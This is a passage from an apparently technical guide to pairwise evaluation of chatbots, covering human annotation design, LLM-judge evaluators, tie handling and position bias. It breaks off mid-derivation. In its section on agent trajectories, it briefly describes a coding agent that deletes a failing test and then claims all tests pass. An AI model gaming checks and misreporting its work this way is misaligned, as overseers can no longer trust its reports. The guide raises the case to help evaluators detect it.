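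Annotators can answer a single overall question quickly, and they decide for themselves what matters. Having them judge each criterion separately helps to explain the result. If the new customer-service prompt wins on tone in 130 of 200 pairs but loses on accuracy in 120, a single overall question could produce a narrow win for either version, depending on how the annotators weighed the two criteria. In Potato's sample set-up, annotators compare the responses on fluency, then on relevance, and then overall. The team can then see whether the overall verdict follows one criterion more than the other.

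Some teams also collect absolute scores, since a comparison cannot show whether the winner is good enough to use. Cohere's annotators score each answer from 1 to 5 and can mark common kinds of failure before they choose between the two. In Label Studio's tutorial, the annotator picks a winner and then rates its quality, which helps the team spot a model that wins with two-star answers. Scoring takes extra time, and doing it first may influence the choice, since an annotator who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 is unlikely to prefer the lower-scored one.

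### One annotator per pair or several

Teams often ask three to five people to judge every item. If the only question is which system is better overall, they may get a more precise answer by having one person judge each pair and adding more pairs. Suppose that the chance of preferring the new system varies between pairs with variance v, and that individual verdicts on a given pair vary around that chance with average variance w. With n pairs and k annotators for each, the variance of the estimated win rate is

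v/n + w/(nk)

For a fixed total of B = nk reviews, this equals (kv + w)/B, which is smallest when k is 1. Reviewing the same pair again reduces only the noise in its verdicts, whereas reviewing a new pair also provides evidence about a different question. With 600 reviews, v = 0.05 and w = 0.20, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points for 200 pairs judged three times each and 2.0 points for 600 pairs judged once each.

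Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*. They counted the verdicts needed to identify the better of two systems under a rule that required 99.9% confidence. Simulated annotators preferred the better system about 61% of the time on average in the easy case and 53% in the hard one.

| Annotators per pair | Verdicts needed, easy case | Verdicts needed, hard case |
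|---|---|---|
| One | 338 | 4,491 |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 461 | 6,729 |
| Five, by majority | 722 | 10,850 |
| Seven, by majority | 866 | 13,302 |

Assigning one annotator to each pair also required the fewest verdicts when Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues tested these arrangements with crowdworkers. The simulation assumed that all annotators were competent and that new pairs took no work to produce. In practice, someone has to write the extra questions and run both systems on them.

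The advantage of using more pairs also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, recommend asking more people about each item. They used ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness, not pairwise verdicts, and simulated two models that differed in how well they reproduced those ratings. When the measure depended on the full spread of opinion, 40 or more raters per item often worked best on the safety data. When only the most common answer counted, one rater per item was sometimes enough. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, for binary comparisons with a large budget, labelling new items can be better than collecting repeated labels, but only under certain assumptions.

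Pandita and colleagues also warn against treating verdicts from the same people as independent. On the toxicity data, 500 ratings seemed enough to show that one model was more accurate, but it took 2,500 when the simulation accounted for the same people having rated each batch of 20 comments. In the customer-service example, three people who all dislike exclamation marks could decide all 200 pairs. The team should therefore record who gave each verdict and, if possible, spread the work among more people.

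A team that wants several opinions can reduce the number of reviews by asking a third annotator only about pairs on which the first two disagree. When the first two agree, a third cannot change the majority. For example, if two people judge all 200 pairs on a single criterion and disagree on 60, a third person needs to judge only those 60. That makes 460 reviews instead of 600, with the same majority verdicts. This takes some planning in LangSmith because the number of annotators is set for the whole queue. Alternatively, one person can judge most pairs and three people can judge a random 50, which is enough for a rough measure of agreement.

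### Guidelines, pilots and test pairs

Quality control starts with written guidelines that settle foreseeable disputes, such as whether a correct but rude answer beats a polite one with a small mistake, and whether annotators may look up facts. In HelpSteer3, annotators could search the internet but could not use language models, and they had to explain each choice in 10 to 50 words. For programming questions, they had to consider whether the code contained enough comments, and in the multilingual part, they had to penalise replies in the wrong language.

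A pilot round tests whether the guidelines work. All the annotators judge the same 20 or so pairs, discuss the ones they disagreed on, and revise the guidelines before the main work begins. The pilot pairs should not count towards the final result, because the annotators have discussed them. Some projects also use a trial to select annotators. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier HelpSteer project admitted only people who had passed a training course and preliminary assignments. HelpSteer3, which involved more than 6,400 annotators, required a relevant degree for judging science questions and experience as a software engineer for judging code.

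Repeating some pairs during the main work tests whether annotators agree with themselves. *PARIKSHA*, the study of Indian-language answers, repeated 10% of the comparisons with the two answers in opposite positions, and people gave a consistent verdict on more than 90% of these, on average. In the customer-service example, repeating 20 pairs for all three annotators would add 60 reviews, or two hours. The repeats should come long enough after the originals that annotators do not remember their earlier verdicts.

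Known-answer pairs test whether annotators are paying attention. One of the two outputs should be plainly worse, for example because it stops in the middle of a sentence or answers a different question. Suppose the queue contains ten such pairs and an annotator has to get at least eight right. Someone who guesses at random would pass about 5% of the time, while someone who is right on 95% of such pairs would pass about 99% of the time. Known-answer pairs cannot test an annotator's taste, and close pairs should not be used for this purpose because an annotator who fails one might simply disagree with the developer.

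Adjudication means giving disputed pairs to another person, usually a more experienced one, for a final decision. The adjudicator should not know which system produced which output either. The team should store the final decision alongside the original verdicts so it can still see how often its annotators disagreed.

### Carelessness and taste

Two annotators may disagree because one of them missed something or because they want different things from an answer. If one didn't notice that the model made up a refund policy, the team should correct that annotator's verdict. If one prefers short answers and the other prefers detailed ones, both verdicts are right, and customers probably differ in the same way.

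Repeated pairs and written reasons help to show whether a disagreement comes from carelessness, outputs of nearly equal quality, or different tastes. An annotator who keeps changing their verdict on the same pairs is either careless or judging outputs of nearly equal quality, and known-answer pairs can show which is more likely. If two annotators are each consistent on repeated pairs but disagree with each other, and one writes "gets to the point" while the other writes "explains the reason for the fee", they probably have different tastes, and adjudication would only replace their preferences with the adjudicator's.

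The HelpSteer projects filtered out much of the disagreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, on a scale from −3 to 3, and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be discarded. In HelpSteer2 this raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Also removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

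Wang and colleagues consider this filtering an effective way to remove unusual judgements, but it was bound to raise agreement because it selects judgements that agree with one another. The figure of 0.489 is the better guide to how consistently the annotators worked. HelpSteer3 reports a kappa of 0.890, also after filtering. It acknowledges that a large disagreement may mean that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important, but the filter treats both cases the same way.

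Such filtering makes sense for training data, where a confusing example may do more harm than a missing one, but in an evaluation it can exaggerate the difference between two systems, A and B. Suppose annotators agree that B is better on 90 of 200 pairs and that A is better on 50, and split evenly on the other 60. B's win rate is 60% if each disputed pair counts as half a win, but 64% if the team discards those pairs.

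### Choosing pairs worth judging

Pairs of equally good outputs provide little information about which model is better. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to put such pairs at the end of the queue. In one example, the models had to write a sentence containing "kitchen", "sit" and "table". One wrote about a man sitting at a table in a kitchen, and the other wrote that the kitchen sits at the table. Annotators can choose between these immediately, whereas two sensible sentences about a swimming pool would probably end in a tie.

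Boubdir and colleagues ranked pairs by how dissimilar the two outputs were, using a quantity called KL divergence:

KL = Σ a_i log(a_i / b_i)

Here a_i is the probability that the first model gave to the i-th word or word fragment of its own output, b_i is the equivalent for the second model, and the sum runs over all positions after the probabilities for each output have been rescaled to add up to 1. The measure therefore compares the models' confidence at each position, not the text they wrote. For two sizes of Flan-T5, an early Google model, the top fifth of the ranked list had 54% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22%. For the larger Flan-T5 against the larger Dolly, the list had slightly more ties than a random selection.

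Judging only the top of such a list could distort the win rate because it leaves out questions on which the systems behave alike. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to decide which questions to judge first, not which to exclude.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, correct for this distortion. Suppose an evaluation has two equally important prompts, and people prefer model B on the first with probability 0.9 and on the second with probability 0.6. B's true win rate is 75%. If annotators see the first prompt three times as often as the second because it is more informative, the raw win rate rises to 82.5%. Weighting each verdict by the prompt's intended share divided by its actual share brings it back to 75%. They use a similar weighting in their test for when annotators can stop.

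That test keeps a running total of evidence for each model, starting at 1. In a simple version with prompts chosen at random, each verdict might multiply the preferred model's total by 1.2 and the other's by 0.8. Annotators stop when one total reaches 20, which keeps the chance of naming the wrong winner to at most 5%, even if the evaluator checks after every verdict. A model that wins 65% of verdicts would typically reach 20 after about 75 verdicts. The earlier rule used by Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues lacks this guarantee because they reapplied a formula meant for a fixed number of verdicts as new ones came in. This made it more likely that the evaluation would end on a lucky streak.

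Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed stored verdicts to test several ways of choosing prompts. The best method had a language model read the prompts and the earlier verdicts and predict where people would have a clear preference. Even this needed fewer verdicts than random selection in only 57–59% of trials. Choosing the prompts on which the outputs differed most in wording beat random selection in 41–44% of trials, and choosing those with the most uncertain outcome beat it in 12–38%. The result for wording does not directly contradict Boubdir and colleagues, who had rejected word overlap as a measure and tried to reduce ties rather than the total number of verdicts.

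Evaluators can save much more by choosing which models to compare. If B clearly beats A and C clearly beats B, an evaluator who only wants a ranking has less need to compare C with A. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used sorting methods based on this idea, together with their stopping rule, to rank between 17 and 46 models. Their best version used about 10% and 22% of the available verdicts in two collections of human votes, and 7% in a collection of GPT-4 verdicts. With 10% of the votes in the first collection, the ranking matched 61.0% of people's preferences, compared with 62.6% for a standard method that used all the votes. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for evaluators who care mainly about the top of the ranking. It uses the results so far to direct more human evaluation to the strongest models,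 and so distinguishes them better.

A company comparing two versions of its own chatbot has a single pair of systems, so it can save annotators' time only by choosing prompts well or stopping early. LangChain suggests starting with answers that customers gave a thumbs-down. A developer can send these to an ordinary queue for diagnosis and to a pairwise queue for comparison with a stronger system. This is a good way to find faults, but the win rate will not represent the chatbot's ordinary work, because the current version has already failed on these questions.

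### Queues and public arenas

In a managed queue, the developer chooses the prompts, the annotators and the criteria, and several people can judge the same pair. A public arena such as Chatbot Arena leaves most of these choices to its visitors, who bring their own questions and vote once, by whatever standard they like. The voting is blind, but nobody trains the visitors or checks their reasons, and there is normally no second vote on the same pair to measure agreement with.

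Unlike hired annotators, the visitors know what they wanted when they asked the question. There are also far more of them, so the results depend less on the tastes of a few people.

Cohere chose a managed evaluation for its own models because an arena can need several thousand votes to rate a new model reliably, and because visitors' questions tend to be simple. Its annotators wrote most of the prompts from scratch, so that the prompts were less likely to be in competing models' training data. Cohere rated a prompt's complexity by the number of requirements it contained. A request for a summary scored 1, and a request for a summary of a certain length scored 2. The final set had about 800 prompts, of which 350 were general, 150 tested reasoning and 300 involved code. An average of 65 annotators contributed to each comparison between two models.

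Controlling the prompts let Cohere see where its model was weak. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview, Command A had a win rate of 47.2% on general prompts but only 30.7% on reasoning. An arena's overall ranking could hide this difference if few visitors asked hard reasoning questions. The disadvantage is that the prompts Cohere chose, and how many of each kind it included, may not match what its customers ask.

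## How a programmatic pairwise evaluator is built

In the customer-service example, three people needed 20 hours to judge 200 pairs of answers. A program that sends the same pairs to an LLM judge can finish in minutes, so a developer can repeat the comparison after every change to the chatbot. But the program will repeat any bug in its code across all 200 pairs, and the bug is easy to miss because the program still produces what looks like a win rate.

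A pairwise evaluator is a function. It takes an input x, two outputs a and b, and sometimes a reference answer r, which is an answer already known to be good. It returns a score for each output and a comment c, which usually contains the judge's reasons:

E(x, a, b, r) = (s_a, s_b, c)

Tools use these terms and numbers differently. In Arize's *Pairwise Evaluator*, an example for the testing tool Phoenix, the "reference" is the rival output. LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications that search documents, uses the term the same way in its own *Pairwise Evaluator*. LangSmith's sample code and Arize's example score a tie as 0, while LlamaIndex scores it as 0.5. Anyone who moves results between tools should therefore store the winner's name as well as the score.

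### From stored results to recorded scores

LangSmith compares results that it has already stored, so the two systems do not run again. LangChain's *Source code for langsmith.evaluation._runner* shows the steps:

1. The program loads the two experiments and stops with an error if they used different datasets.
2. It finds the examples for which both experiments have a result and ignores the rest.
3. It groups the results by example, so that each group contains the rival outputs for one input.
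4. It shuffles each group if the developer has turned this on. The default is off.
5. It passes each group to the evaluator, along with the example.
6. It saves each score and comment with the result it belongs to.

Matching by example avoids the misaligned pairs that chronological matching can produce in LangSmith's annotation queues. But the second step can hide failures. If the new chatbot crashes on 20 of the 200 questions and leaves no results for them, the comparison covers only the other 180, and the crashes don't count against the chatbot. Developers can catch this by checking that the number of pairs equals the number of questions.

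The third step groups all results for the same example, so an experiment that answered each question three times contributes three results to each group. The sample evaluators in LangChain's *evaluate_comparative* stop with an error unless a group has exactly two results.

The shuffle in the fourth step uses no fixed seed, so a second run may show the outputs in a different order. The saved feedback has no field for the order, so unless the evaluator records it elsewhere, such as in the comment, nobody can check later whether the judge chose the first output too often.

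### An evaluator in pseudocode

Arize's example solves both problems. The judge sees only "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", the program derives their order from the text of the two outputs, and the comment records which output came first. The pseudocode below follows this design, but it also shows the judge the question, retries once after an unreadable reply, and gives failures a separate status.

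```
compare(question, old_answer, new_answer, reference):
    if old_answer or new_answer is missing:
        return status "missing", no scores

    order = [old, new]
    if hash(old_answer, new_answer) is odd:
        order = [new, old]

    prompt = criterion + question + reference (if there is one)
             + "Response 1: " + answer from order[1]
             + "Response 2: " + answer from order[2]

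    reply = judge(prompt)            # reasoning first, then verdict
    if reply has no valid verdict:
        reply = judge(prompt + reminder of the format)
    if reply still has no valid verdict:
        return status "failed", no scores, order, raw reply

    if verdict is "tie":  winner = tie
    else:                 winner = order[verdict]
    return status "judged", winner, scores, order, reasoning
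```

A hash turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. About half of all pairs get an odd number, so each system comes first about half the time, and re-running the program gives the same order. Arize notes that a repeatable order also lets a developer reuse the judge's stored replies.

If the hash is odd, the new answer becomes Response 1. When the judge replies "1", the program looks up which system wrote Response 1 and records a win for the new system. Without this lookup, the program would credit the wrong system on every reversed pair. A system that wins 80% of comparisons would then appear to win about 50%, because half of its results would be inverted. Testing the program on a few pairs in which one answer is nonsensical will reveal the bug.

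Hiding the systems' names has no downside, though the evidence that names sway a judge is weaker than it looks. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) told Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, that one of the answers came from "ChatGPT", "Qwen3" or a "Human Expert". Its verdicts were consistent in 91% of cases. But an irrelevant sentence about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter lowered consistency slightly more, to 89%. Much of the change may therefore be due to any added text or to ordinary variation between runs.

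### Failures are not ties

Arize's example labels an unreadable reply "invalid" and an absent answer "missing", but gives both a score of 0, the same as a tie. LangChain's sample code has a similar flaw, since it treats every reply other than 1 or 2 as a tie.

Scoring unreadable judge replies as 0 can make two systems look more alike than they are. In Arize's scoring, a win for the new output counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If the new output wins 80 of 100 comparisons and loses 20, its average is 0.60. Suppose the developer then switches to another judge and 75 of the 100 replies become unreadable, leaving 20 wins and 5 losses. The average falls to 0.15 although the outputs have not changed. A developer could detect this problem by checking the labels, but not from the average alone. In the variant of Arize's example that judges each pair in both orders, an invalid verdict in either order makes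 the final label "tie", so checking the final labels would not reveal the problem either.

Leaving failures out is better, but may not be enough. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) exclude failed calls and abstentions from their totals, and note that different comparisons therefore cover different sets of items. This could bias a result if the judge fails mostly on one kind of item, such as very long answers, and one system does better on those.

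Reporting the number of pairs on which the judge failed lets a reader see how much those failures could change the win rate. Suppose the new system has 90 wins, 70 losses and 20 ties, and the judge failed on another 20 pairs. With ties counted as half a win, the win rate is 55.6% without the failed pairs. It would be 50% if the new system had lost all 20 and 60% if it had won them all. A missing answer is the system's failure rather than the judge's, so the developer may reasonably count it as a loss if users would have received nothing.

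Developers can prevent many parsing failures by making the judge fill in a fixed format. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses LLM judges to grade single answers, does this and retries each call up to three times, with pauses of up to 30 seconds. A fixed format does not help if the judge refuses to answer or reaches its output limit. Retrying helps with network errors, but a judge at temperature zero may give the same bad reply to the same prompt. Microsoft's *Grader*, which documents the pairwise evaluator in the testing tool Vally, describes a better approach, in which Vally sends the judge a reminder of what to submit after an invalid reply, up to two times.

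### One criterion or several

A developer can prompt the judge to decide which response is better overall, to assess several criteria at once, or to assess one criterion per call. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on up to five criteria for pairs of responses to questions about images. In one example, two models narrated a comic-book panel for blind people. The first response was more complete and more accurate, while the second described the picture in more detail but got the colours of the characters' shirts wrong. An overall verdict would not show that each response had an advantage.

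People preferred different responses on different criteria in 68.9% of the 299 open-ended cases, though Xiong and colleagues had deliberately kept pairs with such conflicts. Even when assessing one criterion at a time, the strongest LLM judges matched people on every criterion in only about a third of the open-ended cases. When judges assessed all the criteria in one pass, they became more likely to favour the same response on each.

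Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the assessment on others. It seems no worse in LLM judges than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly scores for different essay traits still correlated after a statistical adjustment. On one set of essays, the median correlation for 12 LLM judges was 0.19, while two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the judges' median was 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. Each essay was scored separately, so the halo effect could be stronger or weaker when a judge compares two outputs.

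A developer who needs to know why one version won should use a separate judge call for each criterion. This multiplies the number of calls, but Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost rises by much less. One overall question is enough for a developer who only wants to know which version the judge prefers, provided they state in the prompt what should matter most.

### Whether to allow a tie

Some judges declare a tie when a decision is difficult. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, to compare generated images. On pairs where people had a clear preference, the judge chose the image they preferred 54.9% of the time when it could declare a tie and 83.9% when it could not. Li and colleagues call this tendency "laziness bias" and recommend forcing a choice.

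The tie option made the remaining verdicts more accurate. With it, the judge declared a tie on about 39% of these pairs and chose the wrong image on only 6.5%, so it was right in 89% of the cases where it named a winner. Without the option, it was wrong on 16% of all the pairs. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it was right on about 75% of the pairs it would otherwise have called ties. Forcing a choice therefore recovered useful information but also produced more errors.

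Other judges, such as GPT-5 and the models that Tripathi and colleagues tested, hardly use the option. A developer can test a particular judge on some pairs that people consider equal and some with a clear winner.

Forcing a choice makes sense when the developer has to pick one output anyway. It is riskier when the developer wants to know whether two versions differ at all. Yagubyan warns that a forced choice can turn a weak or absent preference into an unstable verdict. As a compromise, GenArena makes the judge choose each time but shows it each pair in both orders, and the program records a tie if the two choices conflict.

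### Reference answers

A judge that can't identify the right answer may choose a more convincing wrong one. A reference answer can help, but mostly when the prompt explains how to use it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models as judges and five datasets of human verdicts. GPT-4o, which is stronger than any of the judges, wrote most of the references.

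Adding a reference to two existing prompts, with little guidance on how to use it, raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0% with one prompt and from 72.5% to 74.8% with the other. Shi and colleagues then wrote a prompt that instructed the judge to check facts against the reference, study why it was a good response and penalise unnecessary additions. Average accuracy reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for their own prompt without a reference. The judges also agreed with one another in 81.4% of cases, up from 76.6%.

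The benefit of a reference answer depended on the task. On pairs designed to mislead a judge, adding one to a plain prompt raised accuracy from 67.8% to 74.9%. On MT-Bench, the best prompt with a reference reached 76.7%, compared with 76.5% for an older prompt without one. Open-ended questions have many good answers, and a judge that relies too much on a reference may penalise a good answer merely for being different. A weak or mistaken reference could also mislead the judge.

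Some criteria should be judged without a reference answer. AG2 shows the judge a reference answer by default, but developers can turn this off for criteria such as grounding, which is whether the sources given to the system support its response. A response can match the reference answer even when those sources don't support it.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict. Shi and colleagues found that this did not help their 11 judges, whose average accuracy was 71.2% with an explanation and 72.3% without. But Jayarao and colleagues found a large benefit from the Qwen 3 models' built-in "thinking" mode, in which the models write out intermediate steps before answering. The table compares the 4B model's performance with this mode and with several alternatives on the four parts of RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences.

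| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Seven solved examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 7.2–9.0 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2–1.6 |
| Thinking mode | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5–2.5 |

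Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points, mostly through gains on the hard chat and reasoning tasks. On safety, a rubric worked better than thinking, probably because it stated the policy the judge had to apply, such as what counts as a proper refusal. A judge can't work out the developer's policy by reasoning alone. Thinking did not make up for the limited ability of the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), which stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety.

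The two studies used different models and datasets, but the kind of reasoning may explain much of the difference. Qwen 3 was trained to reason, while Shi and colleagues only asked ordinary models to explain themselves.

The reply format can also prevent reasoning from improving the verdict. A language model writes its reply in order, so its verdict can draw only on reasoning it has already written. Arize's format puts the winner before the reason, so the reason can only justify the verdict. One of LangChain's samples tells the judge to begin with a short explanation, but its reply format has room for only a number. The sample in LangChain's reference documentation puts the reasoning field first but doesn't require the judge to fill it in. Field order matters less for a model that has already reasoned in a thinking mode.

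### Reading the judge's probabilities

Before a language model writes a verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or number. Normally the developer sees only the one it writes, but some models also provide the probabilities. An evaluator can then use their average:

expected rating = Σ p(k) × k

where p(k) is the probability of rating k. Suppose a judge sees two responses together and rates each from 1 to 9. For the first response, it gives a 7 a probability of 0.6 and an 8 a probability of 0.4. For the second, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The most likely rating is 7 for both, so they tie. The expected ratings are 7.4 and 7.1, so the first response wins.

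*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, generally worked better than taking the most likely one. It also found that asking the judge for an explanation first often made the results worse, because the judge then spread its probability over fewer ratings. Once a judge has written that the first response is better, it is almost certain to rate that response higher, so the probabilities no longer show how close the decision was.

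A developer may therefore have to choose between letting the judge reason and getting informative probabilities from it. Jayarao and colleagues' results favour reasoning for hard questions with a right answer. Averaging the probabilities is more attractive for quick judgements by a model without a thinking mode, and it needs only one call.

Some newer models return only probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch call them decision models and compared two with LLM judges on single outputs. One, called Jev, made 5,003 judgements for about six cents, while the LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another 4. A decision model cannot return malformed text, so it avoids one source of failures. But it is a poor check on an LLM judge because the two tend to make the same mistakes. On the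 errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

### When a rule is better than a judge

An evaluator doesn't need an LLM judge if code can measure what matters. It can run the same tests on two programs and choose the one that passes more. It can also check which of two summaries stays within a 100-word limit, or which of two customer-service replies contains fewer forbidden phrases.

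Rules are cheap to run, easy to explain, and usually give the same result every time. A confident tone doesn't affect their results, though it did affect those of the LLM judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested. Microsoft's *Grader Catalog* lists rules for Vally that search an output for a pattern or run a command and check the result. Microsoft says its rule-based checks finish in under two seconds, and that LLM judges run only if the developer asks for them.

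Even a simple rule can contain a position bias. One of LangChain's samples prefers the longer output, a rule described in the code as "not actually useful in real life". It picks the first output if that one is longer and the second otherwise, so the second always wins when the lengths are equal. Outputs of equal length should tie, which requires an explicit case for equality in the rule.

When a rule measures each output separately, comparing the outputs adds no information. A program that passes 18 of 20 tests gets the same count regardless of which program it is compared with. The developer should store both programs' counts, because a record of only the winner would not distinguish 18 against 17 from 18 against 3.

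Rules fail when they measure only part of what matters. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and a reply can avoid every forbidden phrase without answering the question. Arize suggests another option that takes little compute: convert texts into lists of numbers called embeddings and measure how similar they are. An evaluator could then choose the output closer to a reference answer. Arize warns that this method misses some answers that express the same meaning in different words, which an LLM judge would recognise.

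Combining a rule with an LLM judge often works best. In the customer-service example, any reply that promises a refund against company policy could lose to one that does not, and the LLM judge could compare only pairs in which both replies pass this rule. The developer should report how many pairs each method decided, because a 60% win rate means something different if most of the wins came from the refund rule.

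### Comparing agents by their steps

An AI agent works in several steps, such as searching files, running commands and correcting its mistakes. Comparing only final answers may miss important differences in those steps. For example, two coding agents might both report that they have fixed a bug and that all tests now pass, when one corrected the program and the other deleted the failing test. A judge that sees only their final messages might prefer the second agent's message because it is better written.

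Vally compares the full records of an agent's steps, called trajectories. According to Microsoft's *CLI*, the developer runs the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks and then starts the comparison. Vally pairs the trajectories by task name and trial number and gives each pair to an LLM judge. The judge has to name a winner on each criterion, say how much better it is and give its reasons. It judges each pair in both orders, and Vally checks whether the results are consistent.

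If each agent attempts a task three times, Vally compares the two agents' first attempts, then their second, then their third. The pairing is arbitrary, since the old agent's first attempt has no special connection with the new agent's first. Comparing each of the old agent's attempts with each of the new agent's would produce nine verdicts instead of three, at three times the cost.

Rules can check many properties of a trajectory without a judge. Microsoft's *why vally* gives examples, such as whether the agent used the file-writing tool, finished in fewer than five turns and avoided forbidden tools. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes a package that can match an agent's steps against expected ones or have an LLM judge assess them. LangSmith's pairwise evaluators receive only the top level of each record by default, so a developer who wants the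 judge to see the intermediate steps has to turn on an option that loads them.

Full records are much longer than final answers, which raises the cost and gives the judge more irrelevant material to react to. They may also contain the model's name, so a blind comparison requires removing it from the whole record. Asking about the result and the steps as separate criteria is sensible, because an agent that reached a correct result by strange steps may be acceptable unless those steps were dangerous or expensive.

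Vally's scores are easy to misread. A score of 1 means that agent A was much better, 0.5 means a tie, and 0 means that agent B was much better. By default, a comparison passes if the score is at least 0.5. But Microsoft's instructions make the old version A and the new version B, so a clear improvement scores near 0 and fails the check. The documentation's sample results show a tick when A wins and a cross when B wins, so a developer who expects a tick to mean that the new version is better would keep the wrong one.

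## Position bias and the swapping of answers

An LLM judge can show position bias, a tendency to prefer an output because of where it appears rather than what it says. This bias produces order flips, in which the preferred output changes when the two outputs swap places. For example, if a judge comparing answers from an old and a new chatbot prefers whichever answer comes first, at least one of its two verdicts must be wrong. Because of this bias, Vally and GenArena have the judge compare each pair twice, with the outputs in opposite positions.

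Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of position bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice to get pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent when swapped | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
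| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining replies had the wrong format. These pairs were unusually hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, and the judges would probably have flipped their verdicts less often on ordinary pairs. But the judges could declare a tie when the answers seemed equal, and all three often picked the first answer instead.

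Some of Claude-v1's bias came from the names the prompt gave the two chatbots, "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", rather than from the order of their answers. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the chatbots, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it now favoured the second answer more often than the first (28.7% against 11.2%).

### Order flips and re-run flips

A judge may change its preferred output when the two outputs are swapped because its choices vary at random, rather than because it has a position bias. A judge that chose at random every time would do so on about half of all pairs without favouring either position. An evaluator can measure this random variation by repeating some comparisons in the same order and counting how often the preferred output changes. If order makes no difference, swapping the outputs should change the preferred output about as often as repeating the comparison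 does.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from The Guardian and four LLM judges compare every pair of summaries in both orders. The judges initially favoured the longer summary in about 74% of comparisons, so the researchers had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length. The judges had to name a winner each time, and swapping the order changed the preferred summary on 24–53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout.

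For 50 of the articles, Zarei and colleagues also sent each judge the same prompts three times. The table shows the results when the summaries came before the article.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on repetition | Pairs that flipped when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

Swapping the summaries caused nearly all of GPT-4o mini's order flips. More than half of GPT-OSS-120b's would probably have occurred without the swap, because its reasoning varies between calls. The direction of its flips supports this. On the full set of articles in this layout, it chose the summary shown first both times on 11.3% of pairs and the summary shown second both times on 12.3%, so it had almost no overall preference for either position.

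The gap can be even wider for images. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) showed judges a picture, an instruction for changing it and two edited versions. One judge, Qwen3.5-plus, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the versions swapped places, but only 10.5% when it repeated an identical comparison. Among the five main judges, 10.5% was the highest reversal rate after a repeat and 1.0% was the lowest. A sixth judge, which the researchers analysed separately, reversed 45.5% of its verdicts after a swap and 1.2% after a repeat.

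Consistent verdicts across re-runs are not evidence that a judge is free of position bias. Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable, but the judge may be favouring the same position every time.

### Separating preference from position

An evaluator cannot tell from a single verdict how much of it came from the judge's preference and how much from its position bias. The evaluator can estimate both from a verdict in each order, provided the judge also rates how much better the winner is. Gondara and colleagues did this for judges that compared each candidate response with a fixed response to the same prompt. They scored each verdict as a margin in favour of the first response: 2 if it was much better, 1 if it was slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if the second response was slightly or much better.

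Let q be the judge's preference for the candidate, and b its bias towards the first position. In the forward order, the candidate comes first, so a preference for it raises the margin. In the reversed order, the candidate comes second, so the same preference lowers the margin. The bias stays with the first position in both orders:

forward = q + b

reversed = −q + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b, and adding the two removes q:

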